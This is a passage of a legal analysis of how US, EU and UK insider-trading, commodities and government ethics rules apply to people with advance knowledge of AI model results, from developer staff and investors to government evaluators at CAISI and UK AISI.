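The exchanges' own rules are simpler and often stricter. An exchange can suspend an account, cancel trades and take back profits without proving that a contract is a swap or that anyone committed fraud. Many also forbid companies from trading on their own secrets, although the Act allows such trading. But exchanges can punish only the users they can identify, and a fine from Kalshi deters much less than the threat of prison.

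### Offshore markets and the fight over gambling

Polymarket's main international exchange operates outside the United States. The Commodity Exchange Act's swap rules apply abroad when the activity has a direct and significant connection with US commerce, and lawyers will argue over how that applies to a bet placed in a digital currency. The Google engineer's case may clarify this, according to lawyers at Akin in the Law360 article *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach*. An OpenAI employee who bets from San Francisco using an American company's secret would have a weak argument that the conduct was foreign, while a Google DeepMind researcher doing the same from London would have a better one.

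In a separate dispute, the CFTC claims exclusive authority over these contracts, while Nevada, Arizona and other states argue that they can regulate them as gambling. Law360's *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split* reports that the Ninth Circuit has let Nevada's gambling regulators pursue Kalshi over its sports contracts, a decision that conflicts with another federal appeals court's. If the Supreme Court eventually adopts a narrow definition of a swap, Rule 180.1 could cover fewer event contracts of every kind, including those on model launches.

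Prosecutors could still charge wire fraud, which applies even when no security or swap is involved. They would have to prove that the defendant took property, and courts disagree about when confidential information counts as property. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in New York threw out the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, who had bought digital collectibles shortly before his employer, the marketplace OpenSea, featured them on its homepage. The court did so because the trial judge had let jurors convict even if the information had no commercial value to OpenSea. Prosecutors would therefore need to show that a launch date is commercially valuable to the developer, much as they argue that the "Year in Search" data was valuable to Google.

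Company-specific event contracts could also fall under securities law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading* reports that the SEC has suggested it may claim authority over contracts that resemble security-based swaps or concern events at a particular company. A contract on whether Anthropic will announce a merger is more likely to be covered than one on whether it will release a model by Friday.

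### Bitcoin

US courts and the CFTC treat bitcoin as a commodity. The CFTC's Rule 180.1 covers the sale of "any commodity in interstate commerce", so it can apply even when nobody trades a future or a swap. Arnold & Porter's *Tracking the Expansion of CFTC's Manipulation Rule* (2022) describes a series of cases where the CFTC applied the rule this way to fraud in digital assets.

If the Anthropic researcher shorted bitcoin after seeing an unreleased model weaken the cryptography bitcoin depends on, the government would have to prove that the researcher breached a duty to Anthropic, but not that the researcher owed any duty to other bitcoin owners. The still untested charges against the two former Robinhood engineers rest on similar reasoning.

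The researcher could use the same secret to make the same bet through an exchange-traded fund that holds bitcoin. Shares in the fund are securities, so Rule 10b-5 would also apply, and a different agency would be in charge. A policy that covers only "securities" would apply to trades in the fund but not to trades in bitcoin itself.

### What the companies forbid

For three of the four trades, the case against a researcher depends heavily on what they have promised their employer. Even without a written policy, employees have a general legal duty not to use an employer's confidential information for themselves, but a clear promise is much easier to prove. Contractors may not have this general duty. Bandy and colleagues warn that a policy that covers only securities, or an NDA that only senior staff sign, may not create the duty the government needs to make its case.

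OpenAI's ban on using confidential information for personal gain would cover all four trades without naming any of them, if the written policy is as broad as its spokesperson described. Morrison Foerster similarly recommends putting such a ban in the general code of conduct that every employee must follow, because insider trading policies often cover only senior people and the company's own shares.

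Google has long warned staff in its published code of conduct that using nonpublic information to buy or sell stock, or passing it to others who do, could be insider trading. That warning is about stock, which event contracts are not. Google still called the alleged "Year in Search" bets a serious breach, and a general duty of confidentiality would support that. But an employee accused of such betting would be easier to defend under a warning about stock than under a ban on betting.

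In November 2026, AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* reported that a new Apple filing restricts participation in these markets by both employees and contractors. Covering contractors would matter for AI developers too, because they use crowd workers.

Listed US companies must now file their insider trading policies with their annual reports, so Anthropic should publish its policy in early 2027. The rule covers policies on trading the company's own securities, so Anthropic could comply without revealing what it tells staff about event contracts or bitcoin. OpenAI is private, so it doesn't have to file its policy.

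Davis Wright Tremaine suggests stricter terms, such as banning staff from trading any event contract connected to their employer or their work, whether or not they know a secret. Companies could also require people in sensitive jobs, such as research, to disclose their prediction-market accounts. Breaches of a flat ban are easier to prove than misuse of secrets, because the company has to show only that the employee made the trade. The ban also burdens honest employees very little, as few people need to bet on their own company's launches. But it is harder to enforce than rules on share trading, because brokers can send a company copies of its employees' share trades, and the company gets no such record of trades made from an anonymous cryptocurrency wallet.

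Anthropic also limits conflicts through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which its *Form S-1* (2026) describes as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" who can elect a majority of the board. Trustees with no financial stake do not profit from a badly timed launch. However, the directors they elect and the company's executives may well own shares, and the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the vote on most other shareholder matters.

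### Preset trading plans for everyone

A *preset trading plan* under Rule 10b5-1 lets insiders sell shares regardless of what they know on the day of the sale. They must adopt the plan when they have no material nonpublic information, and it must set the amounts, prices and dates of the trades or a formula for them. After that, they can't influence the trades. Since 2023, directors and executives have had to wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before making the first trade, and other employees 30 days.

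On July 23, 2026, Reuters reported, citing The Information, that Anthropic was considering making all employees sell their shares through such plans after it went public. Companies usually require them only for top executives and some finance and legal staff. Most other employees can sell during windows that open after each quarter's earnings report. Few companies have tried anything similar to what Anthropic was considering. Discussions were continuing, and The Information couldn't learn whether Anthropic had made a decision.

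Trading windows tied to earnings work because an ordinary company's most valuable secret is its quarterly results, which become public just before the window opens. At a company like Anthropic, capability results don't follow that calendar, so a window could open in the same week that hundreds of employees start using a remarkable new model.

A developer's staff may rarely be free of inside information for long enough to adopt a trading plan. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its results, and by then the researchers may have been training another model. The 30-day waiting period is too short to solve this. Someone who improperly adopted a plan on February 25, 2026, the day after staff got the model, could have started selling on March 27, 11 days before publication. If Anthropic allows trading plans, it would do better to choose a few dates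 each year when staff can adopt them, and to make the wait longer than its usual testing period.

Manne pointed out that employees can also profit by not trading, if they cancel a plan to sell shares after seeing an excellent result. Rule 10b-5 doesn't directly apply to that, though employees who cancel often can lose the plan's legal protection. Anthropic could prevent most of this by forbidding cancellations. Such plans wouldn't cover shares in software companies, event contracts or bitcoin, which an employee with a secret might trade instead if the company's own shares were off limits.

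Anthropic was also weighing how much stock existing holders could sell in the offering, and whether to make them wait longer than usual to sell the rest, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. In the prospectus it filed on October 26, Anthropic included existing stockholders among the sellers. Staff could also sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day. This was a fairly good time to let them sell because the company had just published hundreds of facts about its business, but a prospectus won't normally include the test scores of a model still in training.

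### Investors in private developers

Investors in private companies often negotiate *information rights*, which usually entitle them to financial statements and budgets, and sometimes to a seat at board meetings. These rights rarely cover model evaluations explicitly, but a developer raising billions of dollars may still show a large investor what its next model can do, usually under an NDA.

Such an investor isn't an insider in the classical sense, so any duty has to come from the agreement. Under Rule 10b5-2, a promise to keep information confidential creates a duty of trust, but it is less certain that this duty also rules out trading. In 2004 the investor Mark Cuban agreed to keep a company's planned share offering secret, then sold his stake. A federal judge dismissed the SEC's case in 2009, reasoning that Cuban had promised only to keep the information confidential. An appeals court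 revived the case without settling that question, and a jury cleared Cuban in 2013. A developer that wants to stop an investor from shorting software companies after a demonstration should have the investor promise not to use the information as well as not to reveal it.

Private share sales can harm the developer's own staff as well as investors. An employee who sells OpenAI shares to an investor who has seen the next model may get too low a price, and an employee who knows that the next model is disappointing may charge an investor too much. Rule 10b-5 covers both cases if someone breaches a duty. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a private drug company, for buying back its employees' shares at low prices while hiding what investors were willing to pay. Buyers and sellers sometimes sign a letter accepting that the other side may know more. The letter can make it hard to sue the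 other party later, but it doesn't bind the SEC.

### Regulation FD after a company lists

Once a company's shares trade publicly, *Regulation FD* (for "fair disclosure") limits what it can tell investors in private. If a senior executive intentionally gives material nonpublic information to a fund manager, an analyst or a shareholder who is likely to trade, the company must publish the information at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, which generally means within 24 hours or before the next day's trading starts, whichever is later.

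Anthropic's chief executive can't give a fund manager a private preview of the next Claude unless the manager expressly agrees to keep it confidential. Before its listing, Anthropic could give such previews freely, and OpenAI still can.

Regulation FD doesn't generally cover what a company tells customers, suppliers, journalists or government officials. The exception is necessary because a developer couldn't test a model with customers if every test required a press release. But it also means the rule doesn't cover disclosures to most of the people who see a model early. A law firm that tries out an unreleased model is a customer, and only its contract with the developer stops its partners from trading on what they saw. When an early tester is also a shareholder, the developer needs a confidentiality agreement to comply with the rule.

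### Partners that own shares

Some companies that supply AI developers also own part of them. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the holders of its Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". These shares carry almost no votes, but a cloud or chip company learns about a model through its business dealings with the developer. Class N shares generally become ordinary Class A shares when the partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. In July 2026, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a chip deal, The Information reported.

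If an AMD employee learned about that deal early, buying AMD shares would be classical insider trading, and trading shares of Nvidia, AMD's main rival, would be shadow trading. Once Anthropic was listed, an AMD employee who traded its shares using confidential information about its chip orders would be misappropriating information from AMD, Anthropic or both, depending on the contracts.

The problem of a company trading on its own secrets also arises when it owns stock in a partner that is also a rival. Google held $94.1 billion of SpaceX stock in July 2026, and SpaceX owns xAI, which competes with Google DeepMind. If a very strong new Gemini model lowered SpaceX's value by 1%, Google's stake would lose about $940 million. Google could avoid part of that loss by selling some of the stock before the launch. Because the secret would be Google's own, the misappropriation theory wouldn't stop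 the sale unless Google also had confidential information from SpaceX or had promised not to sell.

Directors can also have conflicts. In July 2026, OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives to its board, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of Bank of New York Mellon. Both owe OpenAI a duty of loyalty, which covers what they learn as directors. Securities firms must have written procedures to prevent the misuse of inside information, and banks typically set up barriers between staff who know a client's secrets and staff who trade. Those barriers work less well for a chief executive, who manages both groups.

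A listed cybersecurity company with early access to a model has the most varied set of secrets. Its staff may know that a partnership announcement is coming, how good the model is, and which other companies' products have serious flaws. The company's insider trading policy probably covers the partnership. Shorting the shares of a vendor with a flawed product would breach the developer's trust if the access agreement limits how partners can use what they learn. It would also breach the company's trust if its policy covers other companies' shares. A bank with a trading desk could also learn of flaws in widely used software by using the same model to check its own systems.

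### Former staff and paid experts

The law restricts how people who leave a developer use its secrets, but not how they use their general skills. A researcher who leaves in March knowing that a model will launch in June can't trade on that knowledge in April, because confidentiality duties normally continue after a job ends. But the researcher can use a general sense of how quickly models improve, even if they gained it at work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started a hedge fund in 2024 based on views about AI progress that he had published in a long essay, so anyone could trade on them.

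Opinions and secrets can be hard to separate in practice. A former employee may be confident in the opinion that larger models will keep getting better because they know that the latest training run worked, which is a secret. Six months after someone leaves, most of the results they saw are public or obsolete, so a fund that hires people directly from developers could keep them away from related trades for about that long. US investment advisers must already have written policies against the misuse of inside information, though the law doesn't require any particular waiting period.

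Funds can also get information through *expert networks*, companies that arrange paid calls between investors and people who know an industry. An engineer can legally explain on such a call how developers test models, but telling the client how an unreleased model scored is a tip, and the fee is the personal benefit that *Dirks* requires. In 2011 Walter Shimoon, an executive at the electronics supplier Flextronics, pleaded guilty after selling secrets through an expert network, including details of an unreleased Apple product. Developers can avoid the problem by forbidding staff to take these calls, as many technology companies do.

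### Europe and Britain

Under EU and UK law, whether someone may trade depends mainly on the information they have, and much less on whether they owed anyone a duty. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, and the version Britain kept after leaving the EU, prohibit people from trading on information that they know or should know is inside information. Inside information must be precise, nonpublic and likely to have a significant effect on prices, and it can relate to a company indirectly.

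European rules make shadow trading cases much simpler. Suppose a researcher in Paris learns that an unreleased model can do most of what the German software company SAP sells, and shorts SAP's shares. A regulator wouldn't need to read the employer's trading policy to bring a case. The rules probably also bar an AI developer from trading SAP's shares based on its own results, though US law mostly allows this. They also treat canceling an existing order because of inside information as insider dealing, so a researcher who cancels an order to sell shares after seeing a good result can break the law.

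The rules apply to securities that trade on European or British markets. Many US shares also trade on German exchanges, so the EU rules can cover them too. The EU has had similar rules for crypto-assets, including bitcoin, since the end of 2024, and Britain plans to introduce its own in 2027.

Trading law covers event contracts less clearly. Britain may treat a bet on a launch date as gambling, and cheating at gambling is a crime there. In 2025 the Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, some of whom allegedly knew the date in advance. A Google DeepMind employee in London who bets on a Gemini launch might face the same charge.

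The table sets out the position under US law for people who have advance knowledge of a capability result or a launch date.

| Person | Developer's own shares | Other companies' shares | Event contract on a launch | Bitcoin | Source of the duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's employee or director | Banned | Probably banned if company policy covers them; otherwise uncertain until the Panuwat ruling | Banned if the contract is a swap; exchange rules usually ban it too | Banned if it breaches a duty to the employer | Job or board seat, company policy, NDA |
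| The developer itself | Banned while it holds material secrets | Mostly allowed | Mostly allowed by law, but many exchanges forbid it | Mostly allowed | Duty to its own shareholders |
| Investor or business partner with an NDA | Probably banned | Depends on whether the NDA limits use as well as disclosure | Same, plus exchange rules | Same | The NDA |
| Early-access customer without an NDA | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed by law; exchange rules may forbid it | Probably allowed | Usually none |
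| Former employee | Banned for secrets they still hold | Depends on the confidentiality terms that continue | Same, plus exchange rules | Same | Continuing duty of confidentiality |
| Someone who receives a tip | Banned if they know or should know that the tipper breached a duty for a benefit | Same | Probably the same, but courts have rarely tested it | Probably the same | Passed on from the tipper |
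| Outsider who works it out from public clues | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | None |

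## What ethics rules cover for government evaluators and officials

A CAISI employee who tests an unreleased Claude model has to obey the same trading laws as an Anthropic employee. But Anthropic's testers can hold as many Anthropic shares as they like, while a government tester may have to stop working on the model because of what they own, even if they never trade. Most federal ethics rules long predate AI model testing. They cover shares fairly well, but event contracts and ties to a former employer less well.

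### Testing a company's model while owning its shares

Section 208 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that they know affects their finances. Giving advice counts as taking part, so a tester who only advises can break the law. The law also counts the interests of the employee's spouse and minor children, any organization the employee works for or helps run, and any company with which the employee is negotiating a job.

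Small holdings are exempt. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* sets these limits, which include what a spouse and minor children own:

| Holding | Most an employee can own and still take part |
| --- | --- |
| Listed shares in the companies directly involved, such as Anthropic in a test of Claude | $15,000 in total |
| Listed shares in other companies the matter affects, such as a rival | $25,000 in total, including any shares in the first row |
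| Listed shares, when the matter is a general rule for an industry | $25,000 in one company and $50,000 in all |
| Funds that concentrate on the affected sector | $50,000 in total |
| Diversified funds | No limit |

In 2002, the Office of Government Ethics (OGE) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000 and created the exemption for sector funds (*Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*). Inflation has since cut the value of $15,000 by more than 40%. In 2026 the agency's list of current rule changes, *Public Participation Opportunities*, included nothing on these limits.

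Suppose a CAISI tester has $80,000 in a technology fund that owns Alphabet shares. To work on Google's Gemini models, the tester would have to get a waiver or sell at least $30,000 of the fund to get down to the $50,000 limit. A $35,000 holding would be allowed unless the tester's spouse had another $40,000 in a similar fund, because the two holdings are counted together. No limit would apply to an S&P 500 fund. If Alphabet made up 6% of that fund, a tester with $500,000 in it would indirectly own $30,000 of Alphabet, twice the $15,000 they could own directly.

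Funds built around a theme such as AI are harder to classify, and the Office of Government Ethics issued guidance in September 2024 on when they count as sector funds. An agency can also set stricter rules for its own staff. In 2024 the SEC banned its employees from owning certain sector funds, according to a notice listed by that office. The Commerce Department could do the same for staff at CAISI.

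A volatile share price can move a tester's holding across the $15,000 limit within hours. On the day Anthropic listed, 150 of its shares were worth $16,725 at the opening price and $14,250 by mid-afternoon. A tester who knows that their shares have risen above the limit has to stop work on the company's models, sell the excess or get a waiver. The exemption covers only listed shares, so owning even one OpenAI share would keep a tester off that company's models.

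An event contract can also disqualify an employee. In *Restrictions on Employee Trades in Prediction Markets* (2026), the Department of Agriculture (USDA) told its staff that anyone who buys one must immediately stop working on any USDA matter that would directly affect the contract's outcome. If the Commerce Department read the law the same way, a tester who held even one contract on Claude's launch date couldn't test Claude. The exemptions for small holdings probably wouldn't help, since they cover only securities. OGE concluded in 2022 that they don't cover cryptocurrencies.

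It makes sense that event contracts have no exemption, because a small stake in them can create a large incentive. Suppose a tester can raise the chance of an on-time launch by 10 percentage points by finishing early. If they hold $15,000 of shares that would rise 5% on the launch, finishing early is worth an expected $75 to them. If they have instead spent $5,000 on 25,000 contracts that each pay $1 if the launch is on time, it is worth $2,500.

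A prosecutor would also have to show that the test had a "direct and predictable" effect on the tester's finances, as the ethics regulations require. Testing is voluntary, and a tester could argue that the result might never affect the company's share price. That argument weakened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models because of their offensive cyber abilities. The department lifted the controls after about two weeks, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. Anthropic said at the time that CAISI's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If a test result can influence whether a company may sell its best model, the effect on the company's value isn't very speculative.

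### Former lab staff and temporary advisers

Some testers used to work at AI developers and may still have unvested shares, which they will receive only after a set period. A tester with unvested OpenAI shares has a financial interest in OpenAI and can't test its models without a waiver. This should be rare, because employees usually lose unvested shares when they leave.

A developer could make an exception for someone joining the government, but that can cause other problems. Section 209 bars outsiders from adding to a federal employee's salary, though it lets the employee stay in a former employer's genuine stock or pension plan. If the developer makes a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job, the ethics regulations generally bar the employee from working on matters involving that company for two years.

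A tester who used to work at Anthropic still faces restrictions after selling all their shares. For a year after leaving the company, they generally shouldn't work on a matter involving it if a reasonable person would question their impartiality. The agency can allow it if it decides the government's need for the tester outweighs that concern.

The government can also hire outside experts as *special Government employees*, who serve for up to 130 days in any 365-day period. They can keep their outside jobs and salaries, but section 208 applies to them and counts their employer's interests as their own. A Microsoft engineer who advised CAISI for 60 days couldn't test a Microsoft model without a waiver. Section 208 doesn't apply to the staff of a private company that tests models for CAISI under contract, so the rules on their conflicts come mostly from the contract.

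An agency can grant two main kinds of waiver from section 208. The first is available to any employee, if the agency decides in advance and in writing that the person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. The second is for temporary members of formal advisory committees, and the agency only has to certify that the need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The second test is easier to meet, because an agency can approve someone with a large interest if it needs them enough.

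The best-known waivers for an AI official went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee. The White House gave him one waiver for each subject, on the grounds that he had sold or was selling most of the investments that raised conflicts. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that he still held 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. A spokesperson for Sacks denied any conflict of interest. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an AI company, since many software companies now sell AI products.

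By mid-2026 Sacks had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The council is an advisory committee, so its temporary members can qualify for the easier kind of waiver.

Anyone can ask an agency for a copy of either kind of waiver, but the agency can withhold parts exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2024 the Office of Government Ethics announced a plan to list recipients of the first kind in a searchable collection.

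### Trading on what the government learns

Section 208 covers taking part in a matter, and simply listening to a briefing doesn't count. A White House official who owns $1 million of Nvidia shares can hear how well an unreleased model performs without violating Section 208. The official would have to stay out of any decision about the model that affects Nvidia, and other rules would bar them from trading on what they heard.

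The broadest ethics rule for government evaluators and officials is section 2635.703 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Use of nonpublic information*. It bars federal employees from using nonpublic information in a financial transaction or letting others misuse it for private gain. It covers any information they get through their job that they know, or should know, isn't public. Unlike Rule 10b-5, it doesn't require the information to be material, and it covers bitcoin and event contracts as well as shares. But the rule applies only to current employees, and a violation usually leads to workplace discipline, not prison.

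The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that officials in all three branches of government owe a duty of trust to the United States and its citizens. An official who trades securities on government secrets can therefore be guilty of insider trading, even without breaking an NDA or a company policy.

The Commodity Exchange Act has its own rule for government information, which Congress passed in 2010. It bars federal employees from using nonpublic information from their positions to trade futures, options or swaps, and bars other people from knowingly trading on what those employees pass to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets and Insider Trading Law* (2026). Lawyers call it the Eddie Murphy rule, a name that Brower (2026), in *The “Eddie Murphy Rule” Comes to Event Contracts*, traces to the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which two brothers bribe an official for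 an early copy of a report on the orange crop. The CFTC has described the case against Van Dyke, the soldier accused of betting on Maduro's capture, as its first use of the rule, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*.

A CAISI tester who bet on a model's launch date would break the Eddie Murphy rule if the contract is a swap. Trading shares or buying bitcoin directly wouldn't break it, though the other rules would still apply.

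Prosecutors have more trouble when the secret is the government's own decision. In *United States v. Blaszczak*, a federal appeals court in New York held that the substance and timing of a federal agency's decision aren't "property" under the wire fraud law or a similar securities fraud law. Suppose one official shorted a software company's shares after seeing an unreleased model's test scores, and another shorted Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, after learning that the export controls were coming. Prosecutors could probably charge the first official with wire fraud because the scores have commercial value to the developer. Charging the second with wire fraud would be harder. Prosecutors could still bring ordinary insider trading charges, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it's unclear whether the reasoning in *Blaszczak* limits those too.

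The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential business information without legal authority. Violators can face a year in prison and lose their jobs. A tester who gives a reporter an unreleased model's scores may break this law even if nobody makes money. Because the law covers only disclosure, it doesn't stop a tester from trading on the scores without telling anyone.

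Section 208 doesn't bind the President or Vice President, because a definition in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Bribery, Graft, and Conflicts of Interest* (2012), excludes them. A President can therefore own a developer's shares while deciding whether that developer may export its models. The regulation on nonpublic information doesn't apply to a President either, but the STOCK Act does, so a President who sold those shares after a secret briefing could be guilty of insider trading. The Eddie Murphy rule covers employees and agents of federal departments and agencies, so it's less clear whether it applies to a President.

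Trump's disclosure reports showed purchases of at least $82 million of bonds from late August to early October 2025, including some issued by Meta and the chipmakers Broadcom and Qualcomm. The administration said an outside financial institution managed the portfolio. If Trump has no say in the trades, his advance knowledge of a model can't influence them. But he may still know what he owns when he makes decisions about AI, a conflict that section 208 would address for most other executive branch officials.

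### What officials have to disclose

Senior officials must file public financial reports. According to PolicyRisk, these cover assets worth more than $1,000, outside income above $200 and agreements about future jobs. The officials must also report most trades of more than $1,000 in individual shares within 45 days. The reports give values only in broad ranges, so they are better at showing that an official has a conflict than how large it is.

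An ordinary CAISI tester probably doesn't file a public financial disclosure report. Agencies can require staff in sensitive jobs to file confidential reports, which ethics officials can check but the public can't. So the people who know the most about a model's results may disclose less to the public than officials who hear a summary. In July 2026, the Office of Government Ethics also exempted certain career employees in a new job category, Schedule Policy/Career, from ethics reporting requirements. The exemption could hide the holdings of some officials who work on AI policy, depending on which jobs the administration puts in the category.

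### New limits on officials' bets

In March 2026, three Democratic members of Congress asked the CFTC and the Office of Government Ethics to tell all federal employees not to use inside information on prediction markets (Craig, Warren and Klobuchar, 2026). The ethics office listed no advisory on the subject through November 30. Individual agencies have made their own rules. USDA's June memo bars staff and their immediate households from trading event contracts on agricultural commodities or the department's programs, even if they have no inside information. They can still bet on sports or film awards. The CFTC bars its own staff from trading any event contract that counts as a swap.

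On April 30 the Senate banned senators and their staff from trading on prediction markets, effective immediately, according to Mondaq's *Betting on Trouble*. The ban covers Senate aides who hear about unreleased models in briefings. The governors of New York and Maryland have also barred state employees from using nonpublic information to profit on these markets, according to Hunton's *Public Company Considerations for Prediction Markets*.

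Several bills in Congress would go further than current ethics rules, but some wouldn't stop a CAISI tester from betting on a model launch. H.R. 7004 covers contracts on government policy, government action and political outcomes, which don't include a company's product launch. H.R. 8076 covers only "specific political events". S. 4188 would cover the tester's bet, because it bars federal employees from using material nonpublic information from their positions to profit on any prediction market contract. S. 4017 would bar senior executive branch officials from betting on matters they work on, so it would cover CAISI's director but probably not most of the staff.

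Other proposals focus on senior officials. *New bill aims to ban stock trading and prediction market betting* (Dawson, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill from Representative Maggie Goodlander that would ban senior officials from doing either. The day before that article appeared, a House committee approved a narrower ban on prediction markets (Roll Call, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*, 2026). In December, two House Democrats announced a bill covering the President, Congress and Supreme Court justices but had not published a bill number, according to *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets* (Tupikova, 2026).

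On November 19 the Senate passed a bill to ban prediction market contracts on war, terrorism, assassination and individual deaths, as Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*. The bill, the first on prediction markets to pass either chamber, restricts the exchanges but not officials, and it would not restrict bets on AI models.

*Executive branch employees must be banned from prediction markets*, by the watchdog group CREW, argues for a complete ban. Such a ban would be easy to understand and would cover employees whose access to inside information nobody had thought about. For example, Intelligize reports that investigators are looking into whether a teleprompter operator for Trump bet on the contents of speeches. But a complete ban would also stop a park ranger from betting on the Oscars. For CAISI, a ban modeled on USDA's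 would probably be enough if it covered all contracts on AI companies and their models.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over ties to Anthropic. Officials gave a gentler account in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), thanking Burns for being willing to serve and saying the department had decided to go in a different direction. The department chose Chris Fall instead, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

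Burns's defenders replied that Burns had given up the Anthropic stock. If so, the shares would no longer have barred Burns from working on Anthropic's models under section 208. The rule on recent employers could still have required a year's recusal, unless the department authorized Burns to take part. Recusal would have been a real limitation for the head of a small testing center, because Anthropic builds some of the models that most need testing. The department could reasonably have wanted a director who could work on all of them.

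But Anthropic was also in a political dispute with the Pentagon, which it had refused to give unrestricted use of its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". Officials may have worried that Burns would favor a former employer, or they may not have wanted someone from a company they were fighting with. Selling stock would do little to reduce concerns about favoritism and would not address officials' hostility toward Anthropic.

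Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, and NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department in August about press reports that the White House had forced out Burns and Fall. Khanna (2026) asked for answers by September 1 and criticized CAISI for not publishing its findings on Chinese models.

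### Whether strict rules keep out good testers

The people best able to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. If joining the government means giving up valuable shares and accepting limits on later jobs, many may refuse. Nimitz Tech's newsletter *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) linked the Burns case to the government's wider trouble recruiting technical staff.

Section 207 of title 18 permanently bars former government employees from trying to influence the government on someone else's behalf about a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. Senior officials must also wait at least a year before lobbying their old agency on any subject. But a CAISI tester can take a job at OpenAI the day after leaving and help prepare its next model for testing, as long as someone else deals with the government. The tester does have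 to stop government work on OpenAI's models once job talks begin.

In September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission dropped a rule that required some former employees to get clearance before working on matters involving the agency. In *Rules of Practice* (2026), the commission wrote that the rule had made it harder to hire economists and technologists, who didn't face similar limits at other agencies. This is decent evidence that specialists avoid an agency whose rules are stricter than those of other agencies. It is weaker evidence that they avoid government work because of rules that apply at every agency, and it doesn't show whether bans on owning shares have any such effect.

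Giving up shares can be expensive, but ethics law is responsible for only part of the cost. Suppose an Anthropic researcher has $1 million of vested shares and $2 million unvested. They would normally lose the unvested shares if they left for any other job. If the government requires them to sell the vested shares, they can apply for a *certificate of divestiture*, which lets them postpone capital gains tax if they put the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds. The ethics rules then cost them any later rise in Anthropic's share price, which could still be a lot of money. Special Government employees can't get the certificate.

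Some people worry that the government already relies too much on people with ties to developers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes White House staff with ties to a nonprofit whose funders included a major investor in Anthropic. Some critics called this a conflict of interest. Section 208 would cover the nonprofit's finances if an official still worked there, but not its donors' investments. A rule that covered donors' investments would exclude a large share of AI safety researchers.

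It seems a fair compromise to require testers to sell their shares but let them work on rivals' models from the first day. This removes the clearest incentive to slant a report and still lets the government use their skills. A longer ban on working for developers afterward would be harder to justify unless the government also paid testers much more.

### Reporting to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 12, 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center.

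*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press article published on November 8, gives a fuller account. Two former officials said CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared the White House might change or tone down the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the center more influence and money. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

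Political dependence is harder to remedy than a financial interest. A tester who owns Anthropic shares can sell them or hand the work to a colleague. If the tester instead fears that a bad report will annoy the White House, there is nothing to sell, and every colleague has the same boss. The pressure can also change direction. In April a CAISI employee might have felt safer criticizing Anthropic than praising it, but a few months later the administration might have wanted a favorable report so that it could lift the export controls.

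A tester who fears being fired has money at stake in a sense, but the exemptions to section 208 cover federal salaries and benefits, except when employees make decisions about their own pay. The exemption is sensible, because without it almost nobody could work for the government, but it means that ethics law does little against political pressure. Fixed terms for directors, a separate budget and a duty to publish results would do more.

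White House involvement also affects how many people have advance knowledge, and for how long. More officials will see results if CAISI's staff report to two more offices. If the center doesn't publish its findings, those officials may know things that investors don't for months after a model's release, so a trading restriction that ended on launch day would be too short.

### Britain and the European Union

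UK AISI is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants. The Civil Service Management Code lets them buy shares freely unless their work requires limits. They must declare any holdings whose value they could increase through their jobs, and sell them if the department tells them to. They also can't take part in decisions that could affect their investments or use official information for private gain. The code has no equivalent of the $15,000 exemption, so a UK AISI tester with even £1,000 of Alphabet shares should stay out of decisions about Gemini that could affect the shares' value. Breaking the code is a disciplinary matter, though insider dealing is also a crime.

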